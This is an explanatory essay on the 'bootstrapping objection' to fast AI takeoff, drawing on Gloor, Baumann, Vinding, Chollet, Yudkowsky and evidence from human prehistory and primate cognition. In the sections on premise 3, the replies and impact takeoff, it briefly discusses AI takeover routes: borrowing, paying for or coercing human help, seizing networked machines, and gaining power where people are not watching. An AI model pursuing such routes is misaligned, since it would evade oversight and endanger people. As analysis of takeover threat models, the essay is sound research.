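# The bootstrapping objection to fast AI takeoff

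## What is the bootstrapping objection?

The bootstrapping objection is a family of arguments against fast AI takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one years or decades. Some writers on AI risk fear that a fast takeoff would leave people no time to respond. People who raise the objection answer that intelligence gives power only in surroundings that contain tools, energy, data and helpers it can use. They argue that even a brilliant new AI would first have to change its surroundings, which would take power it does not yet have. The name comes from the old image of a man lifting himself by his own bootstraps, though the literature has no standard name for these arguments.

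Lukas Gloor gave the idea in its simplest form in a 2017 thought experiment. He imagined a superintelligence, a mind vastly better than any human at every intellectual task, in the Stone Age. It would have no electrical grid, nobody who could replace a broken part and nothing to read. Gloor thought such a mind "would most likely be lost, never achieving anything special". It might run out of electricity before it could influence anything that mattered to its survival.

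### What Gloor and Baumann held

Tobias Baumann published his conversation with Gloor, *Tool use and intelligence*, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering. According to Baumann, the conversation was prompted by the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He thought this was confused, because humans beat lions with weapons, which came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution. He said that a single human without technology rules the Earth about as little as a lion does.

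Gloor replied that the lion could not have used the weapons anyway. He argued that tools increase the benefit of intelligence, and that some environments increase it much more than others. In a bare landscape, the lion would eat Einstein, though perhaps not an indigenous hunter who knows how to keep lions away. In a modern society, the same difference in intelligence matters far more.

Although the Stone Age case illustrates the objection well, Gloor used it as a contrast to argue nearly the opposite. He thought that a superintelligence built now would stand a far better chance of dominating the world than the Stone Age one, since it could get hold of many more tools, and that one built a century from now may find it even easier if nobody guards those tools. He concluded that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances.

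Baumann argued that each modern human is powerful because "billions of agents in the past and present" built tools and passed on knowledge, while nobody ever worked to make a lion powerful. Whether an AI could dominate the world then depends on whether it can use those tools and that knowledge. He found this plausible for anything one can read on Wikipedia, but less plausible for tools that need a body or for tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down.

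Baumann did not hold the full objection either. He gave a "decent probability" to a smarter-than-human AI achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it could not do alone. He doubted a sudden takeoff instead because he expected machines to overtake humans in one domain after another, with common sense and social skill lagging well behind games like Go. He also suspected that much of his disagreement with Gloor was about words. Magnus Vinding, whose views the two had discussed, went further than either of them in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), which treated cognitive abilities as simply more tools.

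### Capability, power and leverage

The word "intelligence" caused the trouble. Gloor pointed out that people use it both for inborn mental machinery and for what that machinery achieves after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools. Baumann wanted to keep it for the inborn part and call the ability to achieve goals "power". Three terms distinguish these ideas.

Capability is what a system can work out or do when it has suitable inputs and tools. Power is what it can bring about in the world with the resources and cooperation it commands. Leverage is whatever turns capability into power, such as tools, money, machines, data, or helpers. The Stone Age superintelligence has enormous capability but almost no leverage, and therefore almost no power. The bootstrapping gap is the interval, measured in time or resources, between having superior capability and having enough leverage to use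 it. An AI can also use borrowed leverage, which people or their existing machines supply, instead of building its own.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses a growth model that illustrates how much leverage can matter. In the model, if the amount of thinking work grows without limit while physical capital and technology stay fixed, world output rises about fourfold and then stops, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as those needed to build a house. This ceiling comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, and it rises as soon as the extra thinking produces better technology or more machines. A fourfold increase in world output would be large, but the model shows how AI capability could grow much faster than its results.

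### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. Superior intelligence gives power only where there is leverage it can use.
2. A new AI's surroundings suit human bodies and human institutions, because people made them for people.
3. Refitting those surroundings takes power that the new AI lacks.
4. So the AI's effects on the world must come slowly, and people will see them coming.

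Gloor and Baumann both accept something close to premise 1, and few people would deny it. Premise 2 is true of some things and false of others. Door handles are made for hands and contracts for legal persons, but software and digital text suit computer programs at least as well as they suit human readers. Gloor had a further doubt, because he thought the very point of cognitive ability is to make the most of whatever tool-like things are available, so a good enough mind might cope with tools that nobody designed for it.

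The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which leaves a gap. Others might lend power to an AI that has none of its own, so the conclusion follows only if the AI cannot borrow power, or cannot borrow enough of it quickly. The word "slowly" also needs support. If the AI had no way to acquire power, its effects would never come. They would come slowly only if it could gain power in small steps, each making the next possible. People would see those steps only if the AI took them where people were looking, and a rented server is easier to miss than a new power station.

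These are claims about causes, which is where experts on AI risk tend to disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared those of optimists and pessimists about existential risk. About 40% of the root disagreements, meaning those that did not derive from another disagreement, concerned what causes what. Another 26% concerned forecasts, and only 19% concerned present facts. The sample is limited to one podcast's guests, but the pattern fits this dispute, in which both sides can agree about what today's machines do and still disagree about what a much better one could cause.

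### Other members of the family

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion, but his constraint is time rather than the energy and tools that the Stone Age machine lacks. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes and comments from a 2014 online reading group, Kelly held that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. One participant in the group gave the example of a mind that infers everything it can from an experiment but must still wait for the experiment to finish. Some experiments, such as observing an astronomical cycle, are slow by nature.

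In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that material and political constraints, rather than a shortage of intelligence, hold back economic growth today. A smart machine may design a better mousetrap, but someone has to make it, and developing new products takes repeated trial and failure with real materials. Fukuyama had also heard an engineer at a leading AI firm suggest that advanced AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. He replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in many poor countries armed gangs profit from the shortage. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming"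 them.

That last inference is hasty. Many cities did get water systems through persuasion, money and law, and a capable AI might learn to use these through people. Fukuyama's objection also addresses only part of the case for takeoff. He doubts that AI will bring explosive economic growth, but he grants that it may bring huge gains in productivity.

Surprisingly little research would settle such cases. The research group Epoch AI points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasts of a transformed world rest on two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that enough highly able AIs could then build things like molecular nanotechnology (machinery that assembles products atom by atom) within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible. On the second, it found almost nobody working out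 how hard the particular technologies are to build, even under stated assumptions about the AIs. The bootstrapping objection is almost entirely about this second claim.

### How fast AI improves and how fast the world changes

"Takeoff speed" can mean either how fast AI systems improve or how fast they change the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the debate, meant the improvement of the machines. He called the passage from human level to radical superintelligence fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three months, fast by the usage adopted here, is moderate in his scheme.) He also offered a simple formula, which *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

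Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Factories, laws and power lines enter the formula only if they affect one of those two quantities.

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued for the same reading. He objected that the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people picture an explosion in the outside world, when it refers to a change inside the AI. He also argued that a sudden takeoff would disrupt society less than a gradual one, because the smarter systems would act with more insight, provided that their designers had given them the right values.

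Other definitions measure AI's effect on the world. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of competing definitions, includes one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson uses both senses, calling them "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff", and notes that either can be faster than the other. Regulation and other bottlenecks might delay the impact of a very capable AI for decades. Or regulation might suppress nearly all economic effects until a hostile AI forcibly disempowers humanity, in which case the impact would arrive faster than the capability did. This second case should worry anyone reassured by premise 3, because the period of small economic effects would give no warning.

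The forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes how people's views combine the two speeds. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year once AI automates all the intellectual work of science. On the classic fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own improvement like this only after machines have automated the physical side of AI production too, so the change is more gradual and appears in the physical world earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect neither kind of takeoff.

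The objection concerns how fast the world changes. A defender of the objection could accept that an AI in a sealed data centre might become vastly more capable in a month, and deny only that the world outside would change much. The objection would apply to the improvement itself only if that improvement required new chips, more electricity or slow experiments.

The speed of a takeoff also depends on how time is measured. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposed measuring takeoff by how long AI systems take to go from, for example, 10% of the world economy to 90%, and distinguished calendar time from "economic time". The world economy doubles about every 20 years, so 40 years of economic time means two doublings, however few calendar years they take. He thought a takeoff might well be quick in calendar time and much slower in economic time. Calendar time matters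 most for the bootstrapping objection, because its conclusion is that people will have time to notice and react, and people do not deliberate faster when the economy speeds up.

The objection matters because it bears on whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage depends on the setting, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Cotra's test is whether a six-month lead in AI would become a lead of centuries in weapons. A large bootstrapping gap would give rivals time to catch up before that happened.

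### Three strengths of the objection

The no-start version, the boldest form of the objection, holds that the AI cannot get started at all. The Stone Age case is an example, and it works because the machine's surroundings contain nothing it can use. A real AI, by contrast, has from its first day chips that somebody supplies with power and owners who want something from it.

According to the slow-start version, an AI could begin to gather leverage but would need years to gather enough. Kelly's argument about slow processes supports this version, as does Cotra's picture of a takeoff that has to wait for physical automation. This version rules out a takeover within weeks but not within a decade.

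In the dependence version of the objection, an AI could gain influence early, perhaps a great deal of it, but still rely on people long afterwards to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it needs. The relevant evidence concerns what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and multiply themselves if all humans were gone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation that included Cotra, a speaker lists robot hands as good as human ones among the things still missing. This kind of dependence protects people less than it might seem to, since kings depended on farmers and still ruled them.

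Evidence against one version of the objection may not refute another. If an AI earned money online and used it to hire people, that would refute the no-start version and weaken the slow-start version, but the AI would still need those people.

### The main replies

Replies to the objection focus on a gap in premise 3 and describe three ways the AI could begin without first rebuilding the world. It might improve its own software on existing chips until it is so capable that it needs only a little leverage. It might pay, persuade or, as Baumann suggested, coerce people to sign contracts, carry boxes and run laboratories for it. Or it might take control of machines that people have already connected to networks. Gloor illustrated this last route with a film in which a supercomputer controls the street lights, and added that it works only in a society that is already thoroughly computerised.

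## Was human intelligence powerful before humans had tools and culture?

Gloor imagines a superintelligence in the Stone Age, but people with brains much like ours actually lived in those conditions for nearly all of human history. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. They have farmed for about 12,000 years, or 4% of that time, and had industry for about 250, or less than 0.1%. This timeline is the main historical evidence for the bootstrapping objection, because human capabilities grew enormously between the first farm and the first power station even though brains changed little.

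Researchers disagree about when human brains became fully modern. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, a paper on the economics of prehistory, mentions a controversial view that this happened only 40,000 years ago. Even if that is right, people then made very little technical progress for tens of thousands of years. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, add that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals that have limited minds and cannot learn from one another. For example, a termite mound compares well in complexity with a hunter's windbreak.

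### Why cleverness alone achieves so little

Cumulative culture is the process by which people keep useful changes from earlier generations and add their own, until their tools and practices are better than anyone could invent in a lifetime. In *The cultural niche* (2011), the same three researchers argue that this process, more than individual intelligence, explains how humans came to live almost everywhere on land. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and reasoning about causes, but they deny that this advantage would be enough for humans to spread so widely.

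They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in Arctic Canada, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there made clothes from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. With no trees for fuel, they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To get the fat, a hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and wait beside it in the dark, sometimes for hours, with a harpoon whose head detached inside the animal. A newcomer, however clever, would have to work all this out before freezing to death.

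In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the North-West Passage, with two ships and nearly 130 men. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and everyone died. Boyd and colleagues call cases like this "the lost European explorer experiment", in which people with ordinary human intelligence and plenty of time fail to learn what the locals know. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen began the first of two winters on the same island. He asked the Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

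But Franklin's expedition is a poor experiment. Bayne (2020), in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, points out that the expedition was bigger than an Inuit settlement in the region and had no interpreter. After leaving the ships, the men walked along coasts with almost no people or game. Many of them might have starved there even if they had been expert hunters.

Bayne's own comparison, with John Ross's 1829 expedition to a nearby region, is more useful. The party of 23 men, which included Ross and his nephew James, survived four Arctic winters with only three deaths. James spoke the local language fluently, and the party bought fur clothing and thousands of salmon from its neighbours. But all this help did not automatically give the Rosses their neighbours' tacit knowledge. James's guides could build a snow house in under 45 minutes, a technique the Rosses never mastered. On one journey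 James lost six of his eight dogs because he did not know that they needed a day of rest after four days on the trail.

Boyd and colleagues give better evidence from the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group could not hunt caribou, and it caught few fish although the streams were full of them. People remembered that the tools had existed but could not recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their numbers grew. The Polar Inuit knew their surroundings and had every reason to recreate the tools, so it is hard to blame their failure on bad luck or bad planning.

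Boyd and colleagues also cite Tasmania, but that case is less clear. They argue that Tasmanian tools became simpler after the sea cut the island off from Australia. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), a review of the archaeology disputes this, because the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things such as canoes. Evidence also conflicts on the general rule that larger populations have richer technology. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found this pattern among 40 farming and herding groups. But in the 2019 paper's experiment, people folding paper planes made progress over the generations when they saw only one earlier design, and not when they saw several.

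Copying alone does not explain why culture is so powerful. In the simplest models that Boyd and colleagues describe, copying spreads because it saves people the effort of finding things out. Eventually so many people are copying other copiers that their information is out of date, and the population ends up no better adapted than if nobody had copied. Culture helps only when it also produces better information. People can get better information by saving copying for when it is difficult to find things out themselves, by making small improvements to what they inherit, or by combining the methods of several successful people.

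The history of the kayak keel shows that inventing a useful tool may take little insight. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it swung off course before he could aim. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him with even cruder plates, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. These turned out to hold the boat steady, and hunters spent the next 50 years improving them.

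Individual reasoning can even lead people to abandon a custom that protects them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a 2020 paper, repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but the poison does lasting harm in amounts too small to taste. A sensible cook who stopped when the bitterness had gone would slowly poison the family. A superintelligence could avoid this mistake by measuring the cyanide, but it would need a laboratory to do so.

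### What a chimpanzee cannot learn

If culture alone explained human intelligence, any animal raised among people should benefit from that culture too. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested which abilities humans bring to culture before school has much effect. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children should have done better on every task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans had evolved a special talent for learning from others.

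Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on 16 tasks. Ten were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two quantities was larger. The six social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a puzzle after watching a person solve it.

| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
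| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a puzzle after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that early social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thought. Children learn from the people around them, and what they learn makes them better at learning.

The equal scores on physical tasks may hide differences in ability. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the test compared toddlers with much older animals, and most physical tasks allowed lucky guesses. The children did better on three tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human talent might be for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave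 the tests to 18 monkeys and got results largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens also matched great apes on a similar set of tests in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). Either apes gain surprisingly little from their larger brains, or the tests miss much of the benefit.

The gap in social learning is too wide for these doubts to explain away. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, in some of the richest surroundings of any captive apes, and most still learned nothing from the demonstration. People have also raised chimpanzees at home and taught them signs, but none has learned what an ordinary ten-year-old knows. This supports Gloor's remark that the lion could not have used the weapons anyway. Vinding, who thinks ability is "tools all the way down", could call social learning one more tool, but nobody has managed to give it to a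 chimpanzee.

### Waiting for the weather

Humans had this talent long before they farmed. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that the climate prevented farming during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, which ended when the warmer Holocene began 11,600 years ago. During the ice ages, the air was dry in many regions and contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less.

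The climate was also much less stable during the last ice age. Sea temperatures off California rose and fell by about 8 °C, compared with about 2 °C since. Richerson and colleagues estimate that weather destroys about a tenth of a country's crops even now. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade during the ice age. People would also have needed many generations to develop a diet based on plants, which are often toxic and low in protein, and the climate kept changing before they could finish.

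The Natufians, who lived in the Near East at the end of the Ice Age, are a rough test case. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for about a thousand years, they went back to moving around and hunting. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants once the climate became warm and stable.

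Richerson and colleagues have more trouble explaining why nobody farmed during an earlier warm period, about 130,000 years ago. They answer that people were probably not yet mentally or culturally capable of it, and that the climate may have been less stable than it is now. Their explanation for that period therefore depends at least partly on ability. A good climate was not sufficient for farming, since people in Australia and much of western North America were still hunting and gathering when Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of invention.

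Still, their argument gives the objection its best historical example of an ability that people couldn't use until their environment changed. People had the basic tools for processing plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, but no amount of thought could have made the climate stable enough for farming. The example is less comforting about what can follow a very slow start. Once farming was possible, farmers could feed more people on the same land, so they gradually displaced or converted their neighbours, and almost nobody could opt out.

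### What hunters did with spears

Humans were more powerful than chimpanzees long before the last few thousand years, contrary to what some sceptics say. Boyd and colleagues note that people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000, all without farming. No other land vertebrate has spread so widely.

Humans may also have wiped out most of the world's largest land animals. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more in the recent geological past, of which only 11 survived. The researchers attribute the losses to humans and find little support for climate as a major cause. The animals lost were overwhelmingly large ones, which had survived tens of millions of years of other upheavals. The extinctions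 also happened at different times in different places, and were moderate in Africa and southern Asia but almost total in Australasia.

The dispute is fiercest over North America, which lost at least 37 groups of related species, including the mammoths. People spread there at nearly the same time as the climate changed. According to *Rapid range shifts and megafaunal extinctions associated with late Pleistocene climate change* (2020), archaeological sites show that people hunted at least six of these groups, and many researchers believe that hunting and climate change together caused the extinctions. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021) found that animal numbers correlated with the climate but not with human numbers. Critics objected that nobody has an accurate measure of human numbers for those years, which would make the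 missing correlation weak evidence against a human role. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt responded in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* (2022).

*Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (Múlt-kor, July 2026), a Hungarian magazine report, described a study suggesting that people may have left stone tools beside mammoth bones after scavenging rather than hunting. *Archaeologists tallied bones at 50 Ice Age sites across the Americas* (Dolan, December 2026) reported evidence that people between 14,000 and 11,600 years ago lived mainly on mammoths, giant sloths and similar animals. Scavenging could explain some of those bones, but it seems an unreliable way to feed people spreading across two continents.

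Evidence from elsewhere favours a large human role in the decline of large animals. In Australia, thousands of years separate the arrival of people from the major climate changes. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to estimate their past population sizes. It found that 91% had declined and that declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than changes in climate.

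Most large species survived in southern Africa, but *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline* (Barkai, 2026) found that hunters there gradually turned to smaller prey. Animals weighing over a tonne supplied about half the meat at older sites and 8% at later ones. Barkai leaves open whether people had depleted the larger animals, and notes that the older sites are mostly coastal and the later ones mostly inland.

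If humans caused most of these extinctions, that is evidence against the view that power requires farms and factories. It does not show that raw intelligence was enough, because the hunters had spears, fire and generations of knowledge about animals. The extinctions would also show that destroying things can take much less capability than building them. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters could eliminate a species without planning to, by killing slightly more each year than were born. An AI might likewise be able to do great damage long before it could run an economy.

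### Was the human rise a one-time event?

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from this history. On one view, humans gained their large advantage over other animals when they began to accumulate knowledge instead of starting almost from nothing each generation. No other animal had a comparable culture, and a change like that can happen only once. An AI that accumulated knowledge somewhat faster than people would enter a world that already accumulates it, so its advantage over people would be much smaller than the one humans gained over other apes.

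Some simple arithmetic shows why such a threshold might exist. Suppose that each generation passes on a skill successfully with probability *p*. The skill then lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations:

- at 50%, it lasts 2 generations;
- at 90%, it lasts 10;
- at 95%, it lasts 20;
- at 99%, it lasts 100.

A modest improvement in learning could therefore have let skills survive long enough for people to build on them. The formula has no limit at the human level, however. Human teaching is slow and loses a great deal, while a computer can copy a trained AI exactly, including everything it has learned. If the first jump came from better copying, this might cause another. Copying would not produce new discoveries, though, which may still have to wait for experiments.

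The threshold may not have been sharp either. Bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas did not migrate at first, but over generations they became better at following the spring grass up the mountains. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) presents this as tentative evidence of cumulative culture in an animal, although *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) describes such evidence as limited and contested. According to Richerson and Boyd's *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, the human capacity for cumulative culture evolved over several hundred thousand years, but large, complex societies appeared only in the Holocene. Industry then brought another leap without any new kind of brain, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only one leap was possible.

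Christiano gives a different reason to expect a smoother rise. Evolution selected individuals for having surviving children, not for building culture, so a large gain could go unused until other changes happened to bring it within reach. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps. But developers can overlook things too, as many did when they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for years.

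The opposite view is that there is little reason to expect AI to repeat the long human delay, because AI inherits human culture. Henrich has suggested that early humans faced a start-up problem, since a large brain is worth having only if there is a lot of culture to learn, and a lot of culture requires large brains. AI developers do not have this problem, because the culture already exists, much of it as text that a machine can read, and companies pay for the hardware. In this respect a new AI is closer to Amundsen than to Franklin. But Amundsen also had hands and neighbours who could correct his sewing, and written culture may leave out exactly the things that the Rosses failed to pick up.

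Human prehistory is good evidence that the same intelligence can have very little power or a great deal, depending on its surroundings. It is much weaker evidence about the extent to which greater intelligence could make up for poor surroundings. Franklin's men were no cleverer than the Inuit, and the European conquests were also conflicts between humans. The tests on apes compare minds of different ability, but none above the human level. We therefore have no observations of how a mind far better than ours would have done in a place like King William Island.

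## When does greater intelligence produce greater power?

No one has observed a mind far above the human level, so people have to argue from general principles about how intelligence and surroundings combine to produce power, and therefore about how much a newcomer would gain by being smarter than everyone else.

### The brain as one tool among many

According to Vinding, the ability to achieve goals is the product of a large set of tools, including the brain. People can do almost nothing without a brain, but it is also almost useless on its own. He gives the example of a competent head on a body without arms or legs, which could not escape from a lion.

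Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, examined the book in which Vinding made this case at length, and set out five kinds of tool:

- Cognitive tools are the brain's specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or handling language.
- Anatomical tools are useful parts of the body, such as human vocal cords or a dog's nose.
- Physical tools are devices in the ordinary sense.
- Cultural tools are the language, ideas and ways of thinking that people pick up from one another.
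- Societal tools are the services of a specialised economy. Nobody could make a laptop, or even a pencil, single-handed, but almost anyone can order one.

A new AI would start with an uneven set of tools. Its cognitive tools might be better than anyone's, and it could read most of written culture, but it would have no body and only the devices that people had connected to it. Its access to societal tools is harder to judge. People can buy laptops without understanding chips, and an AI could likewise benefit from a factory without knowing how to run one, provided that somebody accepted its orders and money.

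In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. People could start improving their machines, but he says most machines and energy technology already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency physics allows, so engineers could double that efficiency only a couple of times. He adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware and electricity would soon limit progress.

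The argument from efficiency limits is convincing about the very start of a takeoff, but much less so about the decade that follows. A limit on efficiency caps how much energy one power station can get from its fuel, but not how many power stations can be built. Vinding replies that building more of them also depends on existing machines and energy. That is true, but it limits only how fast the number can grow, and an argument about efficiency doesn't establish how tight that limit is.

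Vinding also doubts that intelligence is a single thing that could take off. He compares it to a country's GDP, an informative number that results from countless causes, and notes that nobody expects GDP to explode when it passes a certain level. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, offers some evidence on whether AI abilities rise together. Among 19 language models with scores on the same five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60% in tests on people. On a set of four tests, the common factor's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the most recent ones, but the 64% comes from only four models.

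So AI abilities have risen together more than Vinding's picture suggests, although partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. All the tests were also exams that a model could take on a computer, so a high score is little evidence of whether anyone would give the model access to a laboratory.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, eyes and a mouth. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He therefore compared improving a brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up a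 factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. Chollet also observed that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world, and concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, put into a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that he knew of no major figure in the debate who thought a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. He argued that some minds work in many more environments than others, which is why humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. He also thought that differences between people are poor evidence about what a much larger or faster mind could do, since all human brains share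 one basic design. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees, he argued, could likewise have concluded that no human would ever build a rocket.

His best point is about quantity. Chollet had shown that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, which does not mean that it needs a lot. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A specialist that always predicts 73% is right from the first flip. A general rule known as Laplace's rule of succession starts out knowing nothing about the coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

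(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The rule estimates the chance of heads as one half before any flips and five sixths after four heads in a row. With the 73% coin, its estimate will probably reach about three quarters within the first dozen flips and settle near 73% after a couple of hundred. The general rule is a little less accurate than the specialist at the start, but it can learn about any coin, including one that lands heads 7% of the time, for which the specialist is useless.

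Yudkowsky's real-world example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries.

Coin flips and games of Go are very cheap, however. AlphaGo Zero had its entire environment, the board and the rules, inside the computer. For learning about the outside world, a rough formula is:

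time to learn = trials needed × time per trial / trials run at once

A more intelligent mind needs fewer trials to learn something. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knows and has experienced. But if each trial takes a year and depends on the result of the last, a mind that needs 200 trials will take 200 years, and one that needs only 12 will still take 12 years. If the trials are independent, a mind could save time by running them in parallel, but it would need money and laboratories, which it may not have.

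The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives another reason for caution about the Go example. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically. Go is an extreme example of such a task because it has a clear winner, and Ord thinks performance may plateau on tasks that can't be checked this way.

Yudkowsky accepted that waiting slows progress. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that they might advance AI 50 times faster. On that guess, bottlenecks would waste 95% of the extra speed, but the researchers would still make 50 years' progress in one year.

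### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguished "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Techne has grown much more than intelligence over history, and it varies more from person to person. They inferred that if machines ever overtook human techne, the transition would probably be prolonged, and that human organisations could control AI.

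Chess gives this inference some support. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses the Elo system, which rates players by their results against one another. A beginner is rated about 300, the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best possible machine is estimated at around 3600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is therefore more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible machine. Computers needed over four decades, and a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

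The result depends on the scale, though. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If Carlsen's strength is 1 on that measure, the beginner's is less than a millionth and the perfect machine's is about 60. The gap between Carlsen and the perfect machine is then far larger than the whole human range. We can't tell from chess which scale is right for predicting power.

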